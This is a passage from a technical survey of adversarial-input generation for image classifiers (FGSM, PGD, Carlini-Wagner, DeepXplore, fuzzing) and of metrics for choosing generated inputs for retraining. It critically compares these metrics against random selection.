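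The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near the image. If pixel value i changes by δᵢ and the gradient there is gᵢ, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. Each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, so each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. For three pixels with gradients 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02 and an ε of 0.1, FGSM makes changes of +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.092. The third pixel changes as much as the first although it contributes a fortieth as much, because the L∞ norm doesn't limit how many pixels may change. Under an L2 budget, the predicted rise is largest when each change is proportional to its gradient.

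The tester then clips the result by moving any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. For a targeted attack, the tester computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the sign term instead of adding it.

FGSM needs only one gradient evaluation, which takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues used it at ε = 0.1 to drive the error rate of a convolutional network on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images to 87.15%. But the loss is only roughly linear, so a long step can overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates on ImageNet of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The error rate barely changed across a sixteenfold increase in budget,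 which suggests that one straight step makes poor use of a larger budget. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that FGSM succeeds less often than other attacks at small ε.

### Many steps: BIM and PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes several short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

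x₀ = x  
xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The clip now also keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 out of 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stops. If the gradient turns negative after the third step, the pixel goes back to 104. FGSM would have moved it to 108 in its only step.

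Recomputing the gradient helps because the gradient at the original image can poorly predict the loss further along the path, as Sotoudeh and Thakur measured. Carlini and Wagner report that the iterated method produces better results than the single step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, adds a random start to BIM. The tester first changes every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, then proceeds as in BIM. "Projected" means that after each step the tester moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Under L∞ this is the clip just described, and under L2 the tester shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. The tester can repeat the search from several random starts and counts the image as broken if any search succeeds.

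The random start matters because the gradient at the original image may be tiny or misleading, a condition called gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that networks trained on FGSM inputs resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, which is odd because a white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well. Training had probably masked the gradient near the original images without making the network much more robust, so it still misclassified adversarial images made on another network. The researchers who found this responded with RAND-FGSM, which takes a random step before the gradient step. PGD applies the same idea to a longer search.

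The number of attack steps can substantially change the measured robust accuracy. Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. A tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated robust accuracy by more than ten points.

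### The smallest change: Carlini-Wagner

FGSM, BIM and PGD ask whether some change within the budget fools the network. The attacks of Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that does. The starting point was the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimises the squared L2 distance from the original image plus a loss for the desired wrong label. Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of this second term can make a dramatic difference. Their L2 attack minimises

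‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(Zₒ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Zₜ is the logit of the target class t, Zₒ is the highest logit among the other classes, and κ is the margin by which the attacker wants Zₜ to exceed Zₒ. With κ = 0, f is positive while Zₒ is higher than Zₜ and reaches zero when the two are equal. The picture in the first section has logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, so an attack aimed at "truck" starts with f = 3.

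The search works as follows:

1. Replace each pixel value with (tanh(w) + 1)/2, where w may be any number. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so no clipping is necessary.
2. Choose a value for c and adjust all the w values by gradient descent to reduce the sum.
3. If the attack fails, raise c to give more weight to changing the label. If it succeeds, lower c to look for a smaller perturbation.
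4. After several values of c, keep the closest image that the network labels t.

The attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images with or without it. The distilled network had looked robust only because the earlier attacks were weak. In one case, Carlini and Wagner made a large ImageNet network misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one brightness step.

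### Strength and cost

The number of gradient evaluations per image is a fair measure of computation because it does not depend on the computer. The settings below are examples, and the times for the 5,000 traffic signs are based on an invented speed of 2,000 evaluations per second.

| Attack | Example setting | Gradient evaluations per image | Time for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 1 | 2.5 seconds |
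| BIM | 10 steps | 10 | 25 seconds |
| PGD | 50 steps, five random starts | 250 | about 10 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner | nine values of c, 1,000 steps each | 9,000 | 6.25 hours |

These are upper limits for BIM and PGD, since the tester can stop on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. Carlini-Wagner has to continue after its first success to search for a misclassified image closer to the original.

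More evaluations do not guarantee a stronger test, because the attacks solve different problems. The traffic-sign requirement sets an L∞ budget, so ten minutes of PGD is more useful to that team than six hours of an L2 attack. Carlini-Wagner is worth the longer run when the team has not yet chosen a budget, because one run measures robust accuracy at many L2 budgets. For example, if the smallest changes it finds for four images have L2 sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, measured robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1.

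A team may reasonably use an attack that needs little compute to produce thousands of images for retraining, and a strong attack to decide whether the network passes. Researchers now often use AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, to make that decision.

### DeepXplore: disagreement in place of a label

Other generators came from software testing, where a test suite is weak if it never runs large parts of the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed an equivalent measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Counting lines of code doesn't work for neural networks because every image passes through the same lines. Ten randomly chosen images ran 100% of a network's Python code but never covered more than 34% of its neurons.

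Their tool, DeepXplore, needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and it needs no labels. It works in a loop:

1. Take an image that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network, j, at random, and a neuron, n, that no test has activated so far.
3. Compute the pixel gradient of the joint objective given below.
4. Adjust the gradient so that it produces only a permitted kind of change, such as brightening or darkening the whole picture by the same amount.
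5. Take a step along it and repeat until network j disagrees with the others, then save the image.

The joint objective, which each step tries to increase, is

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks' probabilities for the original class high, the second lowers network j's probability for that class, and the third raises the neuron's output towards activation. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. If three networks each give "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and λ₁ is 1, the first two terms add up to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. An altered image that leaves two networks at 0.8 and lowers the third to 0.3 scores 1.3, so the search moves towards images like it.

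Disagreement between networks serves as the test oracle. When two networks give different labels to an image that has only one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, and no one has to inspect the image to establish this. Software engineers call this differential testing and have long used it on compilers and other programs. It cannot detect an error that all the networks share, which is a serious gap when they have learned from the same data. It also does not show which network is wrong, so Pei and colleagues assign a label by majority vote, assuming that most of the networks are more likely to be right.

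From 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore produced between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three MNIST networks and at least 1,969 for each of three ImageNet networks. The contribution of the coverage term is less clear. In three runs on MNIST, it raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first run. Pei and colleagues argue that it made the images more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance from the starting image, and images can lie far from their starting point and still resemble one another.

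The retraining experiment is the part of the DeepXplore paper that later work on adversarial retraining cites most. Pei and colleagues trained three small CNNs, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, on the 60,000 MNIST training images. They then added 100 images from DeepXplore, labelled by majority vote, and trained for five more passes through the data. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial ones. Retraining on DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than either alternative.

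The abstract shortens this to an improvement in accuracy "by up to 3%". The figure makes sense only as an advantage over the other retraining sets, because Pei and colleagues list accuracies of 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96% for their three LeNet models, and a gain of three percentage points would take each of them past 100%. It measures general accuracy, not robust accuracy under an attack on the retrained networks, and it comes from three small networks on an easy dataset. The result is a reason to try such images in retraining, but it does not show that they make a classifier robust.

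DeepXplore also needs networks that differ, which limits its use for comparing a network with its retrained successor. When Pei and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet-1 on data that differed by one image, DeepXplore found no disagreement between them within 1,000 steps. When the data differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average. A lightly retrained network may be too similar to the old one for this kind of search to reveal much.

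### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs to see what breaks. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the altered inputs that make the program do something new and alters those again. TensorFuzz (2018) and DeepHunter (2019) brought the method to neural networks. Their loop has four steps:

1. Pick an image from a pool of starting images.
2. Alter it at random, for instance by adding noise, changing the contrast or rotating it.
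3. Run the network. If the label is wrong, or another check fails, save the image as a failure.
4. If the image has produced a new pattern of neuron activity, add it to the pool.

TensorFuzz counts an activation pattern as new when it lies far enough from every earlier one. DeepHunter offers several coverage measures and restricts the alterations so that people should still recognise the object. Neither tool needs the pixel gradient to choose its changes, so fuzzing also works on networks without an available gradient. However, the search is less efficient than one guided by the gradient, because random changes largely cancel out. Testers have also used coverage to rank images for retraining, but whether it ranks them well is a separate question from whether it helps find them.

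### Altered images that people can no longer label

All the methods except DeepXplore's vote copy the label of the starting image, which is safe only while the changes are small. Generators that rotate, redraw or recombine images make larger changes. The resulting image may be invalid, meaning that people can't confidently assign it to any of the classes, or it may be valid but show a different class from the starting image.

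Riccio and Tonella measured both. They ran five generators on three classifiers, starting from images of the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers) and images of pizza for ImageNet. DeepXplore, which they adapted to test a single network, and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network that produces new pictures. DeepJanus redraws the digit as a set of curves, so it ran only on the digit tasks. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task, and all but DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. Two of 220 human judges assessed each image, and the researchers set aside images on which the two disagreed about validity.

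| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: valid images that kept their label | SVHN: valid | SVHN: valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Most of the images were valid, but many had changed class. On SVHN, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Sinvad had the most extreme results on SVHN. Two judges disagreed on 26 of its 100 images and agreed that seven were invalid. Of the 67 valid images, about six still showed a 5. The other 61 or so were counted as classifier failures because the classifier did not label them 5, but the judges did not see a 5 in them either.

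The study is limited because it used one starting class for each dataset, and because house numbers at 32 by 32 pixels are hard to read even before they are altered. The ImageNet results were better, with at least 83% of valid images keeping their label for each of the four generators, but they rest on only 20 images per generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) has since applied the same kind of check, with 364 people, to generators built on newer generative models.

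Automatic filters are only partly reliable. Riccio and Tonella tested two, which learn to reconstruct images like those in the training set and reject any image they reconstruct badly. The filters' results matched people's judgments in 78% of cases. One filter rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people had accepted, apparently because the backgrounds were not perfectly black. On ImageNet, both accepted four Sinvad images that people judged not to show a real object. Neither filter checks the label, so a perfectly drawn 6 still labelled "5" would pass.

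### How an invalid input becomes a wrong label

A mislabelled image causes one false alarm in a test report, but when used for retraining it teaches the network an error. Suppose a generator starts from an image of a 5 and closes the lower loop until anyone would read it as a 6. The network correctly gives "6" a probability of 0.90 and "5" a probability of 0.05. The generator still uses the original label, "5", so it records a failure and adds the image to the repair set as a 5.

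With that label the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0, compared with −ln 0.90 = 0.11 for the correct label. Images with the largest losses affect retraining most, so the mislabelled one has a strong influence. The size of the cross-entropy gradient for each logit equals the difference between the network's probability and the label. The wrong label therefore pushes the logit for "6" down with a strength of 0.90, whereas the correct label would push it up with a strength of 0.10. Enough images like this will make the network classify ordinary sixes as fives, and these errors will appear as negative flips.

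Searching for failures also raises the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose a generator alters 1,000 images and changes the true class of 50, but all keep their original labels. If the network classifies those 50 correctly, its predictions won't match their labels, so the generator saves them as failures. If the network also misclassifies 100 of the other 950, a third of the 150 saved images have wrong labels, compared with 5% of all the altered images. The better the network classifies images whose class has changed, the more of them end up in the repair set.

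DeepXplore's majority vote can cause the same harm in a different way. If two of three networks give an image the same wrong label, the vote adopts that label, and retraining then trains the network that was right to give the wrong label too.

The most reliable safeguard is to have people look at the failures before anyone retrains on them. Two people who each spend five seconds per image on 2,000 images need about five and a half hours between them, and the team can discard every image on which the two disagree with each other or with the stored label. For inputs within a small, well-chosen budget, checking a sample of about a hundred may be enough to confirm that the labels are still correct. Generators that make larger changes need a fuller check, which takes many hours of work when they produce tens of thousands of images.

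## Choosing which inputs to retrain on

A generator can produce far more misclassified images than a team wants to retrain on. In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) ran four attacks for 12 hours and turned 10,000 MNIST test digits into almost 40,000 adversarial inputs. Researchers have proposed many guidance metrics, scores that rank inputs by their expected value for retraining. Several were first designed to find failures, which is a different task from choosing inputs for retraining.

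### What selection saves

Testers usually select inputs because they cannot label them all. Feng and colleagues point out that more than 49,000 workers spent about nine years labelling ImageNet. A team with 100,000 unlabelled camera pictures may be able to pay for labels on only a few hundred. Labelling is much less of a constraint for adversarial inputs, which keep the labels of their originals, although people may still have to check images that a generator has changed a lot.

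Selecting inputs saves generation time only if the tester does it before generating the adversarial versions. The tester therefore has to score the unaltered images and attack only the chosen ones, but an unaltered image's score may be a poor guide to its altered version.

The saving in training time depends on the size of the pool. If a team retrains on MNIST's 60,000 original training images plus 200 adversarial ones, each pass covers 60,200 images. With 2,000 adversarial images, each pass covers 62,000 and takes only 3% longer. Adding all 40,000 would make each pass two thirds longer. A team that adds a few thousand images to a large training set therefore saves little time by choosing them carefully, so a guidance metric is worth using in that case only if it produces a better network.

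### Neuron coverage and surprise

For a set of images T and a threshold t, the neuron coverage that DeepXplore tries to raise is

NC(T) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one image in T) / (all neurons)

The rationale for ranking images by neuron coverage comes from code coverage. Testers can compute the ranking in two ways. The coverage-total method sorts images by how many neurons each one activates. The coverage-additional method repeatedly picks the image that activates the most neurons not yet activated. Suppose image A activates neurons 1 to 6, image B activates neurons 1 to 5, and image C activates neurons 7 to 9. The total method gives the order A, B, C. The additional method gives A, C, B, because B activates no neurons that A hasn't already activated.

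A finer version, k-multisection neuron coverage, records the lowest and highest output of each neuron during training. It divides that range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the images reach. Other versions count outputs outside the range, or neurons that have been among the most active in their layer.

Feng and colleagues found that these coverage measures often give no basis for a ranking. On LeNet-5, with a threshold of 0.75, 22 of the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test digits reached the same coverage as the whole set, so the other 9,978 added nothing. If coverage counts the k most active neurons in each layer, every image gets the same score. Ranking by k-multisection coverage with 10,000 sections had not finished after 12 hours.

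Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in 2019, in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy*. It measures how much an image differs from the training images in the way it activates the network. Let a(x) be the list of outputs that image x produces in a chosen layer. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) is

LSA(x) = −ln f̂(x), where f̂(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

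The sum runs over m training images of the class that the network predicts for x. K is a kernel, a smooth function that is highest at zero, so f̂ is large when many of these images produce activations similar to those of x. A density of 0.2 gives a surprise of 1.6, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) also takes account of the other classes:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(xₐ)‖ / ‖a(xₐ) − a(x_b)‖

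Here xₐ is the training image in the predicted class whose activations are closest to those of x, and x_b is the training image from any other class that is closest to xₐ. If x is at a distance of 2 from the nearest "cat" image, and that image is at a distance of 5 from the nearest image of another class, DSA is 0.4. If x were at a distance of 6 from the "cat" image instead, DSA would be 1.2, and x would be farther from that image than that image is from another class. Both measures are based on the idea that a network is more likely to be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on.

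### DeepGini and entropy

Uncertainty metrics need only the class probabilities. DeepGini scores an image as

DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. If someone drew two labels at random according to these probabilities, this would be the chance of drawing two different ones. Softmax entropy is an older measure of the same kind:

H(x) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N)

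With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. Both scores are highest when all classes are equally likely.

| Class probabilities | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.03 nats |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.39 nats |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.06 nats |

Feng and colleagues regard DeepGini and entropy as almost equivalent and prefer DeepGini because it avoids logarithms. The two measures can still rank images differently. An image with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a DeepGini score of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a DeepGini score of 0.47 and an entropy of 0.82. The first image therefore ranks higher under DeepGini but lower under entropy.

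The third row of the table shows a weakness in both metrics. If the second class is correct in every row, the network is confidently wrong about the third image, with a loss of 5.3 compared with 1.2 for the first, yet both metrics rank the third image last.

How DeepGini ranks an adversarial input depends on the attack. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the two highest probabilities close together, so DeepGini ranks the input near the top. PGD run for all its steps keeps raising the loss after the label changes, so it can produce a confident error that DeepGini ranks near the bottom.

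*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to this weakness in any score based on confusion between classes. Such scores catch errors near the boundary between two classes but can miss images that lie far from the training data and still receive a confident label. Scores based on how unusual an image is can miss the errors near the boundary. The paper therefore combines the two, using the distance from an image's features to the nearest training images of each class. In 14 of 18 comparisons, this method was more effective than 23 others at putting failures near the front of the queue. The result leaves open whether retraining on those images helps more.

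A more basic objection to using uncertainty metrics on adversarial inputs is that the tester already knows which ones the network gets wrong. DeepGini estimates how likely an image is to be misclassified, which is useful when nobody knows its label, but the tester made the adversarial image from a labelled one. Using DeepGini here therefore requires a different justification, which Feng and colleagues take from active learning, the study of which examples a model should learn from next. They argue that the network learns most from images near a class boundary.

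### The first-order loss of RobOT

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, designed a metric that uses the correct label. They began from adversarial training, which trains on images with the highest loss that an attack can find within the budget. Ranking inputs by their loss would be the simplest way to imitate it. However, some originals are much easier to push to a high loss than others, so losses from different originals are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much further the loss could rise within the budget, as predicted by the gradient. Their first-order loss (FOL) for an altered image x′ is

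FOL(x′) = max (x − x′) · g

where g is the pixel gradient at x′ and x can be any image within the budget around the original, x₀. Under the L∞ norm, the best move for each pixel is to the end of its permitted range in the direction of its gradient. Adding up the predicted gains gives

FOL(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x₀) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

The three pixels used earlier to explain FGSM had gradients of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02, with an ε of 0.1. At the unaltered image, FOL is 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092. FGSM then moves all three pixels to their limits. If the gradient stays the same, FOL falls to zero because no permitted move would raise the predicted loss. If the first pixel's gradient changes to −0.3, FOL is 0.06 because moving that pixel back through its whole range of 0.2 would raise the predicted loss by 0.2 × 0.3. A low score therefore suggests that the attack has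 reached at least a local peak of the loss, while a high score shows that it stopped short.

The FOL score has two weaknesses. A low score can come from a failed attack, because the gradient is also tiny when the network is very sure of the correct label. For the L2 norm, Wang and colleagues use ε‖g‖₂, which leaves out the term for the distance already travelled and so is exact only at the original image. An image at the edge of the budget can therefore get a high score even though every permitted move would lower its loss.

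Two strategies select images with high scores as well as low ones. The first takes half of the selection from each end of the ranking. The second divides the range of scores into equal sections and draws the same number of images at random from each. Both produce a mixture of strong and weak adversarial inputs.

| Metric | Images that it favours | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Those that activate new neurons | Outputs of inner neurons |
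| LSA | Those with rare activations for their predicted class | Inner outputs, training images |
| DSA | Those far from their predicted class relative to its distance from others | Inner outputs, training images |
| DeepGini, entropy | Those with evenly spread class probabilities | Class probabilities |
| First-order loss | A mixture of low and high scores | Correct label, pixel gradient |

### Retraining with DeepGini and RobOT

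Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on eight combinations of dataset and network, from LeNet-1 on MNIST to VGG-16 on photographed house numbers. They split the adversarial inputs for each network in half, ranked one half, added its top-ranked images to the training set, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the other half. With the top 10% added, accuracy averaged 96% for DeepGini and between 83% and 85% for nine rankings based on coverage or surprise. One of the widest gaps was for VGG-16 on house numbers, where DeepGini reached 97% and the others reached at most 80%.

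This result is weaker than it looks, because the table of retraining results has no row for random selection. In the same paper, Feng and colleagues found that random order was better than some coverage rankings at finding failures. If the same is true for retraining, a method could beat those rankings without beating random selection. They also measured accuracy on adversarial inputs made against the network before retraining. Finally, the four attacks produced about four versions of each original picture, so one half may contain near copies of pictures in the other.

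Wang and colleagues compared their metric, first-order loss, with DeepGini on four image datasets. They generated one pool of inputs with FGSM and PGD and three more with the testing tools DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. From each pool they selected between 1% and 10%, retrained for 10 more passes (40 for CIFAR-10) and measured accuracy on FGSM and PGD images. Selecting by first-order loss improved accuracy more than selecting by DeepGini in almost every case, with an average advantage of 30% to 85% across pools. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points on three datasets and by 1.7 points on the house-number dataset.

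The advantage also held on images generated by a method not used in retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM and PGD images and tested them on images from DeepXplore. Accuracy was 25% when they had selected the retraining images from both ends of the first-order ranking and 13% when they had used DeepGini. Even with the better selection, the network failed on three quarters of the DeepXplore images.

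Wang and colleagues also did not compare their method with random selection. They explain their results by saying that their selections have higher and more varied losses than DeepGini's, but a random sample would also have more varied losses. They define robustness as accuracy under an attack on the network being measured, but their description of the experiments does not make clear whether they ran a new attack on each retrained network.

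### Whether neuron coverage tracks robustness

RobOT also includes a generator that searches for images with low or high first-order loss. Wang and colleagues compared it with ADAPT, which searches for images that raise neuron coverage. In 20 minutes, ADAPT produced an average of 17,864 failures per dataset and RobOT produced 13,667. Retraining on ADAPT's images raised accuracy on adversarial inputs by 34 points, while retraining on RobOT's smaller set raised it by 51. The gap was widest on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, where ADAPT's images raised accuracy by 27 points and RobOT's by 69. It was much narrower on CIFAR-10, where the gains were 21 points for ADAPT and 27 for RobOT.

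Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) had already challenged the assumption behind coverage-guided testing in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to existing attacks that rewarded higher coverage, to see how this changed the test images. The attacks found fewer failures, the images looked less natural, and the wrong labels were concentrated in fewer classes. Dong and colleagues compared coverage with robustness across many networks and put their conclusion in their title, *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

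Part of the failure comes from the analogy with code. A line of code that never runs can hide a fault that running the other lines would not reveal. But all of a network's neurons take part in classifying every image, and whether a neuron exceeds a threshold has no necessary connection with whether the label is right. Two images can activate the same neurons by slightly different amounts and get different labels, and small perturbations tend to produce such pairs.

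Variety among test images may still be useful. Coverage is one rough measure of variety, and a metric that is poor at finding failures can still select a reasonable training set. Researchers therefore have to measure both how well a metric finds failures and how well the classifier performs after retraining on the selected images.

### Fifteen metrics compared

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of selection metrics so far. The researchers tested 15 metrics, including random choice, for three purposes: finding failures, estimating a network's accuracy from a small sample, and choosing inputs for retraining. Their 30 settings covered handwritten digits, steering angles predicted from road images, Android apps and film reviews. Some settings used an ordinary test set, while in others half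 the test set was corrupted, adversarial or otherwise different from the training data. They selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs each time. Five of the metrics do not apply to the eight steering settings, so there were 1,640 combinations of metric, setting and selection size.

The adversarial MNIST setting is closest to adversarial retraining. Half of its 10,000 images were ordinary and half were adversarial, with equal numbers generated by FGSM, BIM and PGD. LeNet-5 classified 50.06% of the whole set correctly. Zhang and colleagues added the selected images to the original training data, retrained, and measured the gain in accuracy on the remaining images. The figures below are averages over the four selection sizes, so each metric picked 125 images on average.

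| Selection by | Failures among the 125 images | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 61 | 38.34 points |
| k-multisection coverage | 15 | 37.42 points |
| DSA | 125 | 37.01 points |

Selecting images by entropy produced a gain of 35.99 points, 2.35 less than selecting them at random. Every image that DSA selected was a failure, compared with about half of the random ones and an eighth of those chosen by k-multisection coverage, but the gains from these three methods differed by little more than a point. DeepReduce, which is designed to match the test set with as few images as possible, gained only 9.8 points.

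Fifteen failures among more than 60,000 training images probably produced such a large gain partly because Zhang and colleagues measured it on adversarial images generated before the retraining. Those images are tuned to the old weights and can lose their effect when further training shifts the weights, whichever images the tester adds. If so, part of the gain doesn't come from the selection, and this kind of experiment can hardly distinguish a good selection metric from a mediocre one. Generating new adversarial images against each retrained network would separate this effect from that of the selection.

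Across the 22 classification settings, k-multisection coverage had the highest average accuracy gain, at 4.37 points, but it was in the statistically best group in only two settings. PACE, which clusters the images and picks representatives from each cluster, averaged 4.15 points and was in the best group in eight settings. It was also about a hundred times faster. Two metrics designed for retraining averaged 4.01 and 2.85 points, and DSA lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average. Gains from most methods varied widely, because they were large under adversarial shift and often close to zero or negative on ordinary data.

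Rankings for retraining also changed with the number of images selected, much more than rankings for finding failures did. One metric picks a varied set of images, measuring variety with features from a separately trained network. It rose from last place to first as the selection grew from 50 to 200 images, and its average gain rose from 0.89 to 4.76 points. DeepGini, entropy and the coverage metrics fell in the ranking over the same range. A ranking published for one selection size is therefore a weak guide to the ranking for another. This also applies to the metric comparison by Durán et al. on five datasets.

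The steering experiments compared retraining on the selected images alone with retraining on those images plus the old training data. Under adversarial shift, with 200 selected images, the score (one minus the typical prediction error) rose by an average of 29.2 points with the mixture and 8.5 with the new images alone. On adversarial Android apps, however, new data alone did better, with a gain of 3.8 points against 0.3 for the mixture. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because an app is represented as a sparse list of features, in which a small change can reverse the label. The steering result is more relevant to image classifiers, though the steering network predicts an angle rather than a class.

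### A 2025 challenge to random choice

In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) argue for prioritising inputs without access to the network's internals. They first train a small substitute network to imitate the one under test, using only its outputs. They then make many slightly altered copies of the substitute and run the adversarial inputs on them. An input whose label changes on many copies is probably close to a class boundary, so they give it high priority.

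The method was tested on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with two attacks and three ways of damaging the copies, for a total of 24 comparisons. It usually found a larger share of the failures than random choice did, but random choice found more in eight comparisons. Random choice did better in seven of the 12 comparisons that used JSMA, an attack that changes a small number of influential pixels.

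These figures need caution because two of the shares of failures in the table exceed 1, which is impossible, and random choice wins in one of those two. The comparison was also easy. Between 25% and 42% of the images were failures, so a random subset would have to include over three quarters of all the images to contain the 77% or more of the failures reported here. Any method that selects so many images will find most of the failures.

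The study's results for DSA also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' classification settings, DSA found the most failures in 21 of 22 cases. Rahman and Eisty found it worse than random choice in 23 of 24 cases. The two groups used different networks and different pools. One group mixed ordinary and adversarial images, while the other used only the output of attacks. Neither group tested which difference was responsible. A tester cannot assume that a metric that finds failures in one pool will find them in another.

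### Why finding failures is a different aim

A metric for finding failures can score each image separately. Ranking 100 misclassified images first is a success for such a metric, even if the images are nearly identical. But testers have to evaluate a training set as a whole, because the network learns much less from a second copy of an image than from the first.

Zhang and colleagues have evidence that retraining on one kind of failure helps much more with similar failures than with others. They grouped misclassified MNIST digits by similarity and retrained LeNet networks on most of one group at a time. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 points on the rest of that group, but by only 21 points on the other groups. Selecting inputs from only one kind of failure would therefore leave most of the other failures uncorrected.

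Retraining only on extreme cases can also distort what the network learns about ordinary images. On Android apps from 2019, retraining on the apps DSA selected lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, even though the classifier had misclassified every one of them. Retraining on randomly selected apps raised it by 0.76 points. The most surprising generated images are also more likely to be invalid or mislabeled.

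On ordinary MNIST digits, where failures were rare, selecting inputs that exposed more failures led to a smaller accuracy gain from retraining. LeNet-5 misclassified only 132 of 10,000 images. When each method selected 125 images, random selection found one failure on average and DeepGini found 51. Yet retraining on the random images raised accuracy by 0.96 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for DeepGini's.

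Part of that difference comes from the measurement. Zhang and colleagues rightly exclude the selected images from the final score, but for DeepGini this removed 51 of the 132 errors that a retrained network could correct. The largest possible gain was therefore about 0.8 points for DeepGini and 1.3 for random choice. DeepGini achieved about 55% of its possible gain, and random choice about 72%. Random choice still does better, but by less than in the raw figures. Testing every retrained network on the same images, set aside before selection, would avoid the problem.

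Estimating accuracy is a separate aim that needs a representative sample. Across the 22 classification settings, estimates were off by an average of about 2 percentage points with random samples and 73 with DSA's selections.

### When random choice is enough

Random choice is a sensible default when the tester has made the adversarial inputs from labelled images. The inputs take their labels from the original images, so nobody has to label them. Most of the pool may already be known failures, and no experiment described here shows that a metric reliably beats a random sample from such a pool. Random selection is also fast. Selecting 200 images in each of seven MNIST settings took Zhang and colleagues 0.15 seconds at random, 25 seconds with DeepGini and 43 minutes with k-multisection coverage.

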